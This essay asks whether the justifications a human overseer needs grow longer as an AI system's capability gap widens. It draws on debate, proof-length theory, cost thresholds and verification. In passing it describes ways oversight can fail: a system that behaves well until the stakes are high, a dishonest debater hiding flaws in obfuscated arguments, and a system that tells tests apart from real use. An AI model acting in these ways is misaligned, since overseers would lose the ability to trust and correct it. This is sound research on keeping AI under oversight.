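# Whether explanations to human overseers grow longer as AI systems become more capable

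## What it means for an explanation to grow with the capability gap

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person or group, the overseer, can approve, refuse or correct what the system proposes. This is fairly easy to arrange while the overseer reasons at least as well as the system. Once the system reasons better, the overseer has to rely on explanations, and it starts to matter how long they need to be. The capability gap is how much better the system is than its overseer at the reasoning a task requires. Researchers disagree about whether explanations must keep getting longer as the gap widens, or whether the part an overseer needs to hear usually stays short.

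Suppose an AI system that runs a hospital group's computers finds a way to recover the encryption key for the patient records. It asks the head of security to approve replacing the cipher within three days, which would take the records offline for most of a day. The attack relies on results about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that she has never seen. The hospital is fictional, but the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted in a blog entry of 1 August that the AI company Anthropic had been using its Claude models to discover real cryptographic weaknesses, in work that cost $100,000 in computing.

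The head of security can approve on trust, refuse, or ask for reasons. If she asks, someone has to start from what she already knows and explain enough for her to decide. A more capable successor to the system would presumably find attacks that rest on even stranger mathematics, but it's unclear whether she would then need a longer explanation.

### A step is a step for somebody

*Expecting Short Inferential Distances*, a 2007 blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, discusses inferential distance, the number of explanatory steps between what a listener already accepts and a conclusion. Yudkowsky suggests that in a band of hunter-gatherers this distance was almost never more than one. Someone who found an oasis only had to say where it was, because everyone already knew what water was for. A modern scientific conclusion may be a hundred steps from anything all listeners share,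 yet people still talk as if the distance were one. When explanations fail, the explainer has usually gone back one step when the listener needed two or more.

The evolutionary part of this is speculation for which the post offers no data, but the concept doesn't depend on it. The post's other example is more useful here. When a biologist tells a physicist that evolution is the simplest explanation of the facts, the physicist is satisfied, having learned long ago why simplicity counts in a theory's favour. A listener without that training finds the same statement mildly interesting but is hardly persuaded by it.

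An explanatory step has to mean one inference that a given overseer can check without further explanation. "This lattice contains an unusually short vector, so the key leaks" is a single step for a cryptographer who works on lattices. The head of security would first need to learn what a lattice is, how the cipher hides a key in one, why short vectors are normally hard to find, and why these ones aren't. The number of steps therefore depends on the overseer as well as the text, and a claim that explanations are getting longer has to specify for whom. The number can also fall while the argument stays the same, if the head of security learns the material or the hospital hires a cryptographer, so any claim about growth has to hold the overseer fixed.

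### Four lengths that people confuse

At least four different things in the hospital case have a length.

- The statement of the conclusion. "Replace the cipher by Friday, because an attacker can recover the key" is one sentence, and it would probably stay about that long however clever the system became.
- The system's own derivation, which may run to many thousands of steps. This can grow enormously without costing the head of security anything, provided that she never has to follow it.
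- The shortest justification that she can follow. This might be the course in lattice theory. It might also be a test: she encrypts a file on a machine that the system cannot reach, hands over only the scrambled version, and waits to see whether the contents come back. If they do, several times running, she has good reason to think the cipher is broken and has learned no lattice theory at all.
- The part that she must read personally. Other people can do some of the checking for her, and so can a rival AI system, in the method called debate. If the system writes its argument as a formal proof, in a language that lets a computer check every step, she still has to read the theorem and its definitions, since the program cannot tell her whether they mean what she thinks they mean.

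Justification length is the length of the shortest justification that a human overseer can follow and that lets her decide correctly. Someone who takes a very long derivation as evidence that explanations are getting out of hand, or who is reassured by a one-sentence conclusion, is looking at the wrong length.

The part a person must read can be a tiny fraction of the argument. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured the files behind OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* and found 20.6 MB of machine-checked proof and 55.6 KB of statements for a human to read, a ratio of 379 to 1. Reading those few kilobytes can still take a non-specialist many steps, because the statements rely on 218 definitions written for these proofs, and the reader has to compare each one with its standard meaning.

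### Understanding, verifying and deciding

How much explanation the head of security needs also depends on whether she wants to understand why the attack works, verify that it works, or only make the right decision about Friday.

The test with the encrypted file gives her verification but no understanding. Mathematicians have recently had to take this distinction seriously. *The Wandering Must Continue* (2026), an essay that discusses OpenAI's machine-checked proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, calls establishing a result and understanding why it holds "distinct achievements". *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) raises the possibility that people will increasingly be able to verify AI systems' discoveries before they can understand them. Verification also has limits. The physics paper *On Rare Nonresonant Regions and Subdiffusive Transport* (2026) points out that a proof checker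 gives very strong assurance that a formal theorem follows from its formal assumptions, but doesn't guarantee that the theorem faithfully represents the original claim.

Deciding correctly can require less information than verification. Suppose a day offline costs the hospital $200,000, a theft of the records would cost $50 million, and the new cipher would prevent it. She should then approve if the chance of such a theft exceeds 0.4%, which requires far less certainty than knowing that the attack works. Deciding can also require more information than verification, because even a perfect demonstration of the attack doesn't show that the new cipher is any better, and no test file can show that it has no vulnerabilities of its own.

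*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) illustrates the same asymmetry with a maze. If an AI system reports that there is a way out and highlights a path, a person can confirm the path by tracing it, which takes far less time than solving the maze. But if the highlighted path runs through a wall, that doesn't prove there is no way out.

Their broader thesis is that explanations improve a person's decisions only to the extent that they let the person verify the answer, and that describing how the system reasoned mostly doesn't help. They tabulate 29 experimental settings in which people made decisions with AI advice, and judge that the explanation allowed verification in five of them. In all five, the person and the AI system together did better than either alone. Three of the other 24 also showed a joint gain, but people who saw only the system's answer and its confidence achieved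 one too, so the gain can't be attributed to the explanation.

This sorting is a little too clean to take at face value, since Fok and Weld judged which explanations allowed verification after the results were published. They also cite several experiments in which explanations raised people's trust in the AI system whether or not it was right. This matters for measuring justification length, because an explanation that wins approval for good and bad proposals alike has persuaded the overseer without justifying anything. Even an explanation that does allow checking may not save any work. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, an article on research by Vasconcelos and colleagues, reports that on hard tasks the explanations in earlier experiments were often as hard to understand as the task itself.

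### Justification length as a function of the gap

Fix one overseer and one kind of decision. Let g be the capability gap, and let e be the error rate that one is willing to accept, where both approving a bad proposal and refusing a good one count as errors. Justification length is then

$$L(g, e) = \min\{\, n : \Pr[\text{overseer errs} \mid \text{gap } g,\ \text{at most } n \text{ steps}] \le e \,\}$$

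L(g, e) is the smallest number of explanatory steps that lets this overseer decide correctly in all but a fraction e of the cases that a system at gap g produces.

L never rises as one tolerates more error, and if e is loose enough it is zero. If 99 in 100 of a system's proposals are good, an overseer who approves everything unread already achieves an error rate of 1%. Explanations only have work to do where she needs to beat blind approval, or where she doesn't know how reliable the system is. (A good record may not tell her much about a system that could behave well until the stakes are high.)

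The capability gap does not affect L for a fixed question. The shortest justification for replacing this cipher has the same length no matter which system looks for it. In practice, a more capable system should be better at finding it, so the explanations overseers receive on old questions might get shorter. If L grows with g, it must be because more capable systems bring different questions, with conclusions that are further from anything the overseer accepts.

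*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a model of AI-assisted work, instead assumes that checking effort scales with the amount of work to check. The human must inspect at least some fixed fraction of the system's output, and that fraction falls towards zero only as trust replaces inspection. Building that trust also takes experience in proportion to the size of the task. If outputs get longer as systems improve, L grows almost by assumption. The assumption looks doubtful as a general rule, because the effort of the encrypted-file test does not depend on the attack's length.

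Let M be the number of steps the overseer can check before the decision is due. In the bounded regime, L(g, e) levels off at or below M as the gap widens, or at least doesn't exceed M at any gap that matters. In the growing regime, L(g, e) exceeds M once the gap is large enough. Beyond that gap, she approves things she can't assess, or refuses things she should approve, more often than e allows.

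People who worry about the growing regime sometimes say that explanations grow without bound. This claim neither implies nor follows from the claim that explanations get too long in practice. Suppose that L rises by ten steps every time the gap doubles. L grows without bound, but after twenty doublings, when the gap is about a million times its original size, the overseer has only 200 more steps to check. Now suppose instead that L never exceeds half a million words of lattice theory. That bound doesn't help the head of security. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) uses a reading speed of 238 words a minute. At that speed, she would get through roughly 340,000 words in three eight-hour days, with no time to check any of them. A theorem that justifications grow without limit would therefore not show that oversight fails at any gap that anyone will meet, and experiments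 with manageable explanations would not show that they remain manageable at wider gaps.

Suzuki and Wang's main theorem concerns the length of completely faithful explanations, from which one could compute the system's whole distribution of outputs for every input. The length of such an explanation plus the logarithm of the system's perplexity, averaged over cases, cannot fall much below the complexity of the environment. Perplexity measures how badly the system predicts the right outputs, and the environment's complexity is the average length of the shortest program that produces the right output from the input. A system that performs well in a complex environment therefore has no short and complete explanation. This does not settle the matter, because the head of security needs an explanation of one proposal, and the theorem sets no minimum length for that. Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining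 only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for the application.

Explaining some conclusions may require new concepts rather than more steps. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines humans who work for ants and cannot convey even the idea of an anteater farm to them. Whether people face a similar limit with AI is an open question. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) conjectures, without offering arguments, that people could understand whatever matters in an AI system given enough time and good explanations.

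### Deferring to a mentor

Whether explanations grow with the capability gap matters for AI systems that hand a decision to a human when they are unsure. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an idealised agent that does this. It keeps enough of its most probable models of the world to cover a set share of its belief, say 95%, and follows the plan whose worst expected reward across those models is highest. It defers to a mentor when its current guess about the mentor's behaviour implies a reward clearly above that worst case, or when the worst case is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of deferring goes to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the one to cause an unprecedented event, for events up to a chosen level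 of computational complexity. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) likewise aims for an agent that nearly matches its mentor while asking less and less often, and *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends that approach. In Cohen and Hutter's model the mentor picks the action and neither party explains anything to the other, so the proofs hold in both the bounded and the growing regime. But the agent can gain more by deferring in the bounded regime, where it could explain its reasons for an unfamiliar plan and the mentor could tell whether the plan was good. In the growing regime it gets whatever the mentor would have done unaided, so the head of security keeps the old cipher. Letting the agent act while the mentor watches for trouble does not solve this problem, because, as Cohen and Hutter warn, a mentor may fail to recognise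 a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even one too complicated for the mentor to stumble into alone.

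## The view that justifications grow without practical limit

The best reason to expect justifications to grow without practical limit is that human experts can have good grounds for a belief and still be unable to convey them to an outsider in a reasonable time. Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem while testing debate with human debaters and judges. They concluded in *Debate update* that experts can be justifiably 90% confident in many more answers than they could defend, in a reasonable time, with a written argument that a layperson could check at every step.

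People who hold this view give two reasons. An expert has concepts that a layperson lacks, and an argument that is short when stated in those concepts becomes much longer without them. The expert may also trust the concepts because of experience and a feel for how to use them, in which case there may be no argument from simpler principles to give the layperson.

Barnes and Christiano's debates concerned physics problems, such as ones about icebergs and a ball on a string. They drew the arguments as trees, in which each claim rests on the claims beneath it. Two trees for the honest side had about 30 claims each with less than half of the tree filled in. At the ends of the branches, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident of a claim to side with the honest debater, which they think is probably too much to ask. If an argument depends on 60 independent claims and each is 99% certain,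 the chance that all of them hold is only about 55%. Judging a long justification therefore takes more time and is less accurate. A dishonest debater can also hide a flaw in a long justification, making what Barnes and Christiano call an obfuscated argument.

### Counting the steps beneath a concept

Suppose the head of security has three working days to check the system's argument that the hospital's cipher is broken. The argument takes twelve steps for a specialist in lattices, but each step uses a concept that the head of security lacks, and explaining it in simpler terms turns one step into ten. If the simpler terms are also unfamiliar, each step expands tenfold again. After d layers of concepts she faces 12 × 10^d steps, which is 12,000 at d = 3. At a minute a step, that would take her 25 eight-hour days.

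But she would only need all of those steps if she forgot each explanation as soon as she had used it. Suppose the whole argument draws on just 30 concepts, and she learns each one once, in ten steps. She then has 300 steps of learning plus the original twelve, or 312 in total, which takes a little over five hours. For an argument of s steps that uses C different concepts, with b steps to explain each one, the two totals are

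$$\text{without reuse: } s\,b^{d} \qquad\qquad \text{with reuse: } s + bC$$

The second total doesn't depend on the number of layers. With six layers, the first total is 12 million, but the second is still 312 if the argument still uses 30 concepts. She saves steps only because concepts recur. If none did, three layers would contain 12 + 120 + 1,200 = 1,332 different concepts, and she would have to work through 13,332 steps even though she forgot nothing.

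So if explanations of this kind keep growing, it should be because C rises with the capability gap or because later concepts take more steps to learn than earlier ones, since greater depth alone is not enough to keep them growing.

This arithmetic assumes every concept has an explanation. A system that has attacked a million lattices may have learned to recognise a weak one at sight, as an experienced nurse can tell that a patient is about to get worse. Barnes and Christiano hypothesise that there are broadly two ways to know something, step-by-step reasoning and generalising from data, and debate is designed for the first. For the second, the head of security could ask for the data, which would be far too long to read, or for a record of how often the system's hunches were right, which is short but, as noted earlier, may not tell her much. This seems to be the hardest part of the view to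 answer, because teaching her more concepts does not help her check a judgement that never rested on an argument.

### What happens to a proof without its lemmas

Logicians have an exact version of the expansion, called cut elimination. A lemma is a statement that a mathematician proves once and then cites. In the proof system Gerhard Gentzen introduced in 1935, the cut rule lets a proof use lemmas. Gentzen showed that any theorem that can be proved with the cut rule can also be proved without it, and he gave a procedure for removing the rule from a proof.

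The converted proof can be so much longer that no fixed number of repeated exponentials bounds the increase, as Pudlak (1998) explains in *The Lengths of Proofs*, a survey of the field. Logicians usually credit this result to Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov, who found it independently in 1979.

Pudlak's proof uses the statement that some very large number is reachable, given two axioms: 0 is reachable, and if x is reachable then so is x + 1. Without lemmas, the only way to prove this statement is to apply the second axiom once for each step from 0 to that number.

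A lemma allows bigger jumps. Call x "good" if adding 2^x to any reachable number gives another reachable number. Then 0 is good, because adding 2^0 is the same as adding 1. If x is good, so is x + 1, because adding 2^x twice adds 2^(x+1). The good numbers therefore obey the same two axioms as the reachable ones, and whenever x is good, 2^x is reachable. The same argument can be repeated on the good numbers, and each repetition adds another exponential. After n repetitions the proof is fairly short (its length is polynomial in n), but as n increases, the number it reaches grows from 1 to 2, 4, 16, 65,536, and then a number with almost 20,000 digits. A proof without lemmas needs at least as many lines as the number it reaches.

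*Cycling in Proofs and Feasibility* (2000) attributes the saving to cycles in the graph of how formulas influence one another through a proof. Any short proof of this kind must contain such cycles, and removing them brings back the huge expansion.

Real mathematics expands in a similar way. Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression is all you need*, measured about 464,000 definitions and theorems in Mathlib, a large library in the proof language Lean. They compared each entry's written length with its length after every reference is replaced by what it stands for, down to primitive terms. The fully expanded length roughly doubles with each layer of definitions, and the library has up to about 300 layers. One entry in algebraic geometry expands to around 10^104 terms. Another, written in only seven tokens (roughly, words or symbols), expands to 10^48. Yet the typical written length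 stays between about 50 and 120 tokens at almost every depth.

These figures support both the expansion argument and the usual reply to it, that people need to learn each lemma only once. If the entries average about 100 tokens, the whole library comes to about 46 million tokens, including everything that the 10^104-term entry depends on. If each token counts as a word, reading the library at the 238 words a minute that Suzuki and Wang use would take about 400 eight-hour days, with no time for checking. Learning each lemma once therefore turns an impossible task into something like a degree course, and the hospital can hire someone who has already taken it. The estimate is probably low, though, because a call to one of Lean's automated tactics counts as a single token even when it stands for a lot of reasoning.

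One weakness of the reply is that lemmas may not stay equally easy to learn. In the ladder proof, "good" is a statement about all reachable numbers, the next notion is a statement about all good numbers, and so on. A person might well need more than ten steps to grasp the sixth notion. Shallow lemmas alone can't shorten a proof nearly as much, because Pudlak's upper bound on how much cut elimination lengthens a proof depends on how deeply nested the proof's formulas are.

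The other weakness is that Mathlib may be an unrepresentative sample. Aksenov and colleagues argue that human mathematics, the part that suits people's minds, is a very thin slice of all the mathematics one could formally derive, and that it differs from the rest because it compresses. They model formal mathematics in general by treating a deduction as an arbitrary string of symbols, and in this model named concepts help much less. A vocabulary of a million words carries at most 20 bits a word, so a typical random string of a million bits would still take about 50,000 words. They prove that a vocabulary which grows only polynomially with length can't shorten all strings in this model by more than a constant factor. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) points out that each new abstraction shortens proofs but increases the number of ways a proof could continue,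 so one has to choose abstractions carefully rather than name everything.

An AI system that searched beyond the mathematics humans study could therefore find true statements that no reasonable course of study would make short. Aksenov and colleagues describe their models as toys, and they hope to use compression to keep AI systems within the mathematics people care about. It also isn't obvious why a decision about hospital records would ever depend on an incompressible theorem. Still, the fact that existing mathematics compresses well is weaker evidence of what future systems will find than it might appear.

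### A polynomial slowdown can still be hopeless

Jonah Brown-Cohen and Geoffrey Irving, who work on debate, consider the hope that the theory of computation limits how long justifications can grow. They do so in discussing AI reasoning that doesn't break down into steps a human can judge. According to the extended Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, can simulate any realistic computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. The system's reasoning and human judgement are both computations. So if the system needs t steps, a version in steps that a person can judge should need at most a polynomial number of steps in t.

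They accept this reasoning but point out that it guarantees very little, because the polynomial could be t^100, which would turn ten of the system's steps into 10^100 human steps. Even with t^3, a thousand steps become a billion, and a person checking one every second without sleeping would need 32 years. Brown-Cohen and Irving also suggest how a large exponent might arise. Like the expert who trusts a concept because of experience, a model might have distilled its training data into a heuristic that gives the answer almost immediately, while a version of the argument that humans could judge might be about as long as the entire dataset.

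The argument successfully removes a reassurance, but it isn't evidence that explanations actually grow this much. The thesis gives only an upper limit, which doesn't rule out t^100. The limit also applies to replaying the system's own computation in smaller steps, whereas a justification can take a completely different route. For example, the head of security hands over an encrypted file and gets the contents back without replaying any of the attack.

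### Short theorems with very long proofs

Results about the length of proofs look more threatening, since they concern the shortest possible proof of a statement. The simplest is that in first-order logic, the standard language of formal mathematics, no computable function of a theorem's length, however fast it grows, puts an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. Suppose there were such a function, f. A computer could then decide whether a 50-symbol statement is provable by calculating f(50), listing every string of symbols up to that length, and checking whether any of them is a proof of the statement. The list is finite and the checking is mechanical, so the computer would always reach an answer. But Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide provability for every statement, so f can't exist.

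Kurt Gödel's 1936 speed-up theorem is the closest analogue in logic to a capability gap. Adding sets of numbers to the arithmetic of whole numbers gives a stronger system, adding sets of those sets gives a stronger one again, and so on. *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (Buss, 2021) states that moving up one level shortens the proofs of some lower-level theorems by more than any given computable function. An AI system that reasoned one level above its overseer could prove in a few lines some theorems that the overseer's own system can prove only at a length nobody could write down.

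Gödel published no proof. Andrzej Mostowski in 1952, and Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski in 1971, proved versions that measure proof length in symbols. Buss (1994), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*, gave the first publicly known proof of the version that measures length in steps, for arithmetic with ordinary addition and multiplication. The paper also proves the stronger claim that some families of theorems all have proofs within a fixed number of steps at the higher level, while no fixed number is enough at the lower one.

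Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's proof shows which sentences can require much longer proofs from the overseer than from the AI system. Let T be the overseer's theory, and let A be an axiom that the system accepts and T can't prove. The proof uses statements of the form "A or B", where B is any statement. The system can prove each one by asserting A and adding "or B". The overseer doesn't have A, so she has to show that B follows from T and the denial of A. If some computable function of the length of the system's proof limited the length of hers, a computer could search up to that limit and decide, for every B, whether it follows from T and the denial of A. No program can do this when T contains even basic arithmetic, so there is no such function. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) includes a machine-checked version, so the theorem itself is not in doubt.

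This result is a somewhat disappointing model of oversight because the sentences with enormous proofs have the form "A or B", where the system has established nothing about B. Nobody would ask a human overseer to act on such a sentence. Pudlak acknowledges that the whole field shared this limitation. In 1998, logicians could prove strong lower bounds on proof length only for artificial statements, or for natural statements in very weak systems. They could not show that a theorem like the four-colour theorem, whose known proofs were all long, lacks a short proof in ordinary set theory, and Pudlak described that goal as very distant.

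### Proofs about finite systems

A hospital network is finite, so undecidability in the strict sense doesn't arise there, but a related difficulty does. Suppose the network has 200 yes-or-no settings, and the AI system claims that no combination of them lets an outsider read a patient's record. If the claim is false, one bad combination, written in 200 symbols, is enough to disprove it. If the claim is true, the head of security needs a proof that covers all the combinations together, because there are about 10^60 of them, too many to check individually.

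Claims like this are, in effect, propositional tautologies, formulas that are true however their variables are set. NP is the class of questions whose "yes" answers have short, quickly checkable evidence, and coNP is the class whose "no" answers do. Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow proved in 1979 that there is a proof system in which every tautology has a proof of polynomial length if and only if NP = coNP. Complexity theorists have long expected the two classes to differ. If they do, then whichever proof system the hospital adopts, some true safety claims will have shortest proofs that grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the claim.

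This is closer to a real oversight problem than Gödel's theorem is, because "nothing can go wrong" is the kind of claim an overseer wants to check. But it too is a statement about worst cases, and it leaves open whether the hard tautologies are common or rare. An engineer also has some choice about which ones come up. The hospital could insist on settings simple enough to have a short proof of safety, and turn down designs that may be better but have no such proof. This would keep the justification short, but the hospital would give up some performance, and might give up more as systems get better at finding clever designs.

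For some proof systems, the lower bounds on proof length don't depend on any conjecture. Pudlak notes that some simple tautologies have only exponentially long proofs in resolution, a simple method that many automated provers rely on. The best-known example is the pigeonhole principle, that n + 1 pigeons can't each have one of n holes to themselves. Armin Haken proved the bound for it in 1985. A person who can count sees immediately that the principle is true, which shows how much a single concept can shorten a justification.

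### The price of one more axiom

If a stronger axiom makes a proof short, an overseer who trusts the axiom can read that proof, and stating the axiom adds only one line. Pudlak himself raises this as a difficulty for giving proof-length results practical meaning. Even if logicians showed that a famous conjecture has no feasible proof in ZF, the usual axioms of set theory, adding the plausible axiom that ZF is consistent might allow a short one.

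He also gives cases where one can calculate the saving. One example is the statement that a theory T contains no contradiction shorter than f(n) symbols, where f is a very fast-growing function. A proof of this statement in T must be at least as long as some fixed power of f(n). Adding the axiom that T is consistent shortens the proof to around log n. Anyone who reasons in T presumably already believes that T is consistent, so in this case the huge gap disappears once she writes that belief down as an axiom.

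This reply works less well when the axiom is unfamiliar. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that T, if consistent, can't prove its own consistency, so no proof within T, however long, will give the overseer the axiom that T is consistent. She has to accept it on other grounds. She has good grounds for accepting the consistency of a theory that mathematicians have used for a century. If an AI system proposes an axiom because it has found the axiom fruitful, she would be relying on the system's experience, and a false axiom could give short proofs of false conclusions.

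An overseer might also have to accept new rules repeatedly. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) puts forward the conjecture that there is no length-optimal proof system, meaning that for every system of propositional proofs, some other system has much shorter proofs of some tautologies. If that is right, there is no final set of rules that an overseer could accept once and then use for everything. The case for the conjecture rests partly on analogy (theories can always be made stronger, and the extra strength probably makes some proofs shorter) and partly on experience with particular systems.

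More powerful theories don't always shorten proofs much, however. *Hilbert's Program Then and Now*, a survey of the philosophy behind proof theory, reports that adding a somewhat stronger form of induction to a basic theory of arithmetic shortens some proofs super-exponentially, but that moving from there to certain richer theories, which also include some axioms about sets of numbers, doesn't make proofs significantly shorter.

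The most encouraging case for an overseer may be a new theory that adds vocabulary but no new conclusions about the old subject. GB covers classes as well as sets. It proves exactly the same statements about sets as ZF, yet Pudlak shows that some of its proofs are shorter by more than any fixed number of exponentials. Someone who trusts only ZF can check once the proof that GB yields nothing new about sets, and then accept every short GB proof of a statement about sets without adopting further axioms. An AI system with unfamiliar concepts could in principle offer the same kind of guarantee, though it's hard to see what it would look like outside mathematics.

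### Irreducible processes and intelligence horizons

Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility suggests another reason why explanations might have to be long. Wolfram argues that the only way to learn the outcome of some processes is to work through every step. If an AI system's advice depended on such a process, an explanation that let the overseer predict the outcome for herself would be about as long as the process.

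If a process has no shortcuts, though, the AI system can't take one either. *Dual Computational Horizons* (2025) argues that the limits set by incompleteness and chaotic dynamics hold for any algorithmic intelligence at any scale, and that no such system can in general work out how far ahead it can predict. A more capable system therefore has no special insight into an irreducible process. It may have more computing time, but the hospital can buy some and run the simulation again. The head of security would then have to check that the simulation models the right thing, but she wouldn't have to follow its steps.

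Li (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, makes the more ambitious claim that physics places an "intelligence horizon" between people and much more capable systems. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least a certain small amount of heat, so an agent with a limited power supply can process only a limited amount of information, B, at a time. Li postulates that an agent can take in a change of state as a single meaningful step only if the change's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it, is at most B. A superintelligence has a much larger B than a person. Li's main example is AlphaGo's Move 37 in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, a move that experts first took for a mistake. To understand such a move, a person would have to break it into steps that each fit within the human B. Li concludes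 that no such chain of steps exists if the strategy is algorithmically irreducible.

The premises don't support this conclusion. Li's formula divides an agent's power by the heat released per bit. For a brain that runs on 20 watts at body temperature, the limit is about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. Someone reading at 238 words a minute takes in about four words a second, or a few dozen bits. The physical limit is therefore about twenty orders of magnitude too high to explain why people have trouble with Go. Li could replace it with a far lower limit measured in psychology experiments, but the horizon would then no longer follow from thermodynamics.

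Kolmogorov complexity is also the wrong measure, because it counts the length of a program and ignores how long the program takes to run. A Go board has 361 points, so nine bits are enough to specify where Move 37 was played. Li's other examples include the deterministic flow of a trillion molecules, which Li treats as knowledge for a superintelligence but opaque to a person. Given the starting state, a fairly short program containing the laws of motion produces that flow. In both cases the difficulty is the amount of computation, which B does not limit. AlphaGo's hardware went through a chain of small steps to reach Move 37, but that chain is far too long for a person to read. There may well be no short chain, but Li does not derive this. Chess endgame tables would perhaps have been a better example, since they contain perfect moves that may have no explanation much shorter than the search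 that found them.

Li also grants that people can easily check whether the superintelligence has succeeded, even if they never learn why, so the horizon limits understanding much more than verification. Pesce (2026) makes a similar concession in *Limits of Truth*, which describes a "discernment horizon" past which a person can no longer judge whether an answer is right because they cannot check the work. But Pesce also holds that a proof checker works equally well on the output of a mind of any size, and that checking an answer takes less work than producing it, whatever the capability gap. If both points are right, people lack help mainly on questions that no mechanical checker covers, and the discernment horizon applies to fewer questions than its definition suggests.

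Another version of the view does not depend on physics and challenges the reply that people can learn lemmas once. *The Legibility Problem*, an Asimov Press essay on AI in science, contrasts science with chess. A chess engine can't change how the pieces move, however strong it becomes, whereas a more powerful scientific intelligence could change the core concepts that people use to describe the world. A concept learned last year saves steps only if this year's arguments still use it. If every generation of systems brought its own concepts, the head of security would have to learn new ones each time. In three eight-hour days, at a minute a step, she can check 1,440 steps. If the argument takes twelve steps and each unfamiliar concept takes ten, she has time for 142 such concepts, and the growing regime begins for her at the 143rd.

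## The view that what a decision needs stays short

The head of security has to choose, usually between two or three options, and her choice may depend on very little of the information the system has. She has to learn 143 new concepts only if she has to follow the system's argument. People who expect explanations to stay short mostly start from this point. Some add that answers that are hard to find are often easy to check, or that the world's large-scale behavior can be summarized simply. The physicist David Deutsch goes further and holds that people can understand anything that can be explained.

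### A million steps and one threshold

Suppose the system now proposes to rebuild the hospital group's network. If the new design works, it saves $2 million. If it fails, the records go offline for weeks and the group loses $98 million. The system estimates the probability of failure, p, with an analysis that takes a million steps. As with the cipher, the head of security should approve when the expected benefit exceeds the expected loss. With a benefit B and a loss D, that means:

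$$(1-p)\,B > p\,D \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p < \frac{B}{B+D}$$

Here the threshold is 2%, and the million steps affect her decision only by determining whether p is above or below it. If another million steps moved the estimate from 0.3% to 0.6%, she would still approve. A more capable successor might calculate p to ten decimal places, but the extra digits would be no use to her. Adding options only slightly increases what she needs to know, since three yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one design from eight, and ten are enough to pick out one from a thousand.

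Mistakes close to the threshold are also fairly cheap. If she approves when p is really above the threshold, her expected loss is (B + D) times the difference, which is $100,000 at p = 2.1% and $8 million at p = 10%. She would need a very precise estimate only when p is close to the threshold, where mistakes cost least.

The argument works well when someone has already listed the options and the head of security can put rough figures on the benefit and the loss. Many operational decisions are like this, such as whether to install an update or shut down a server. The argument works less well for a question like how to run the hospital group over the next ten years, where most of the difficulty is in finding the options and deciding what to value. It also assumes that D includes everything that could go wrong, and the head of security may have no way of knowing whether it does.

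### Knowing the answer and having grounds for it

"The failure probability is below 2%" is a short statement, but so is almost any conclusion, including a dishonest one. The view is right only if the overseer's reasons for believing the statement are also short, and the threshold calculation doesn't show that they are.

It still helps her in two ways. She can estimate the benefit and the loss herself, so she depends on the system only for p. She also no longer needs to establish that the million-step analysis is correct, since p could be below 2% even if the analysis contains mistakes. She only needs some evidence about p, which might come from a source other than the analysis.

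Suppose the hospital can test the new design on a copy of its network, under conditions drawn at random from those it will face in use. If p were 2% or more, the chance of 149 independent trials without a failure would be less than 5%. In general, for a small threshold t, she needs about 3/t trials without a failure to reach this level of confidence. A report of 149 such trials takes a minute to read. The number of trials needed depends on the threshold and on how confident she wants to be, and it is the same whether a modest system or a vastly superhuman one designed the network. Where trials like this are possible, the case for the bounded regime looks strong.

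But the number of trials she needs rises quickly with the stakes. If the benefit stays at $2 million and the possible loss grows to $2 trillion, the threshold falls to about one in a million, and she needs about three million clean trials. For potential catastrophes, the statement she needs to believe is just as short, but testing is unlikely to give her grounds for believing it. She also learns little from trials if an attacker is waiting for the real network, or if the system can distinguish a trial from real use. Some decisions happen only once and allow no trials. In all these cases she again needs an argument, and nothing so far limits its length.

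### Hard to find, easy to check

Sometimes the answer itself is enough to show that it is correct. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking someone to recover them from the product. Finding the primes is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second because it requires only one multiplication. A short object that makes a hard-to-reach conclusion easy to check is called a certificate. Another certificate is the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra, which people found with an AI model in 2026.

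Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, argues in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluation is easier than generation across a wide range of human work. Sports fans can tell who is winning a match they could never play in. Buyers can compare smartphones without being able to build one. Hiring people is worthwhile only if an employer can judge their work in much less time than it takes to do it.

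Leike's most useful evidence comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviewers together spend about 12 hours on it. Yet when two committees assessed the same papers, they reached the same decision 77% of the time, and they agreed 94% of the time on accepting the highest-rated papers.

NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, so two committees that picked papers at random would agree more than 60% of the time, which makes the 77% less impressive than it sounds. At 77% agreement, each committee rejects almost half of what the other accepts. Reviewers evidently extract some information in about a hundredth of the time the work took, but not enough to rely on for a decision like the one about the network. They are also about as capable as the researchers they review, so the experiment provides little evidence about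 a wide capability gap. Sports fans are much less capable than the players, but they can use the score to judge who played better.

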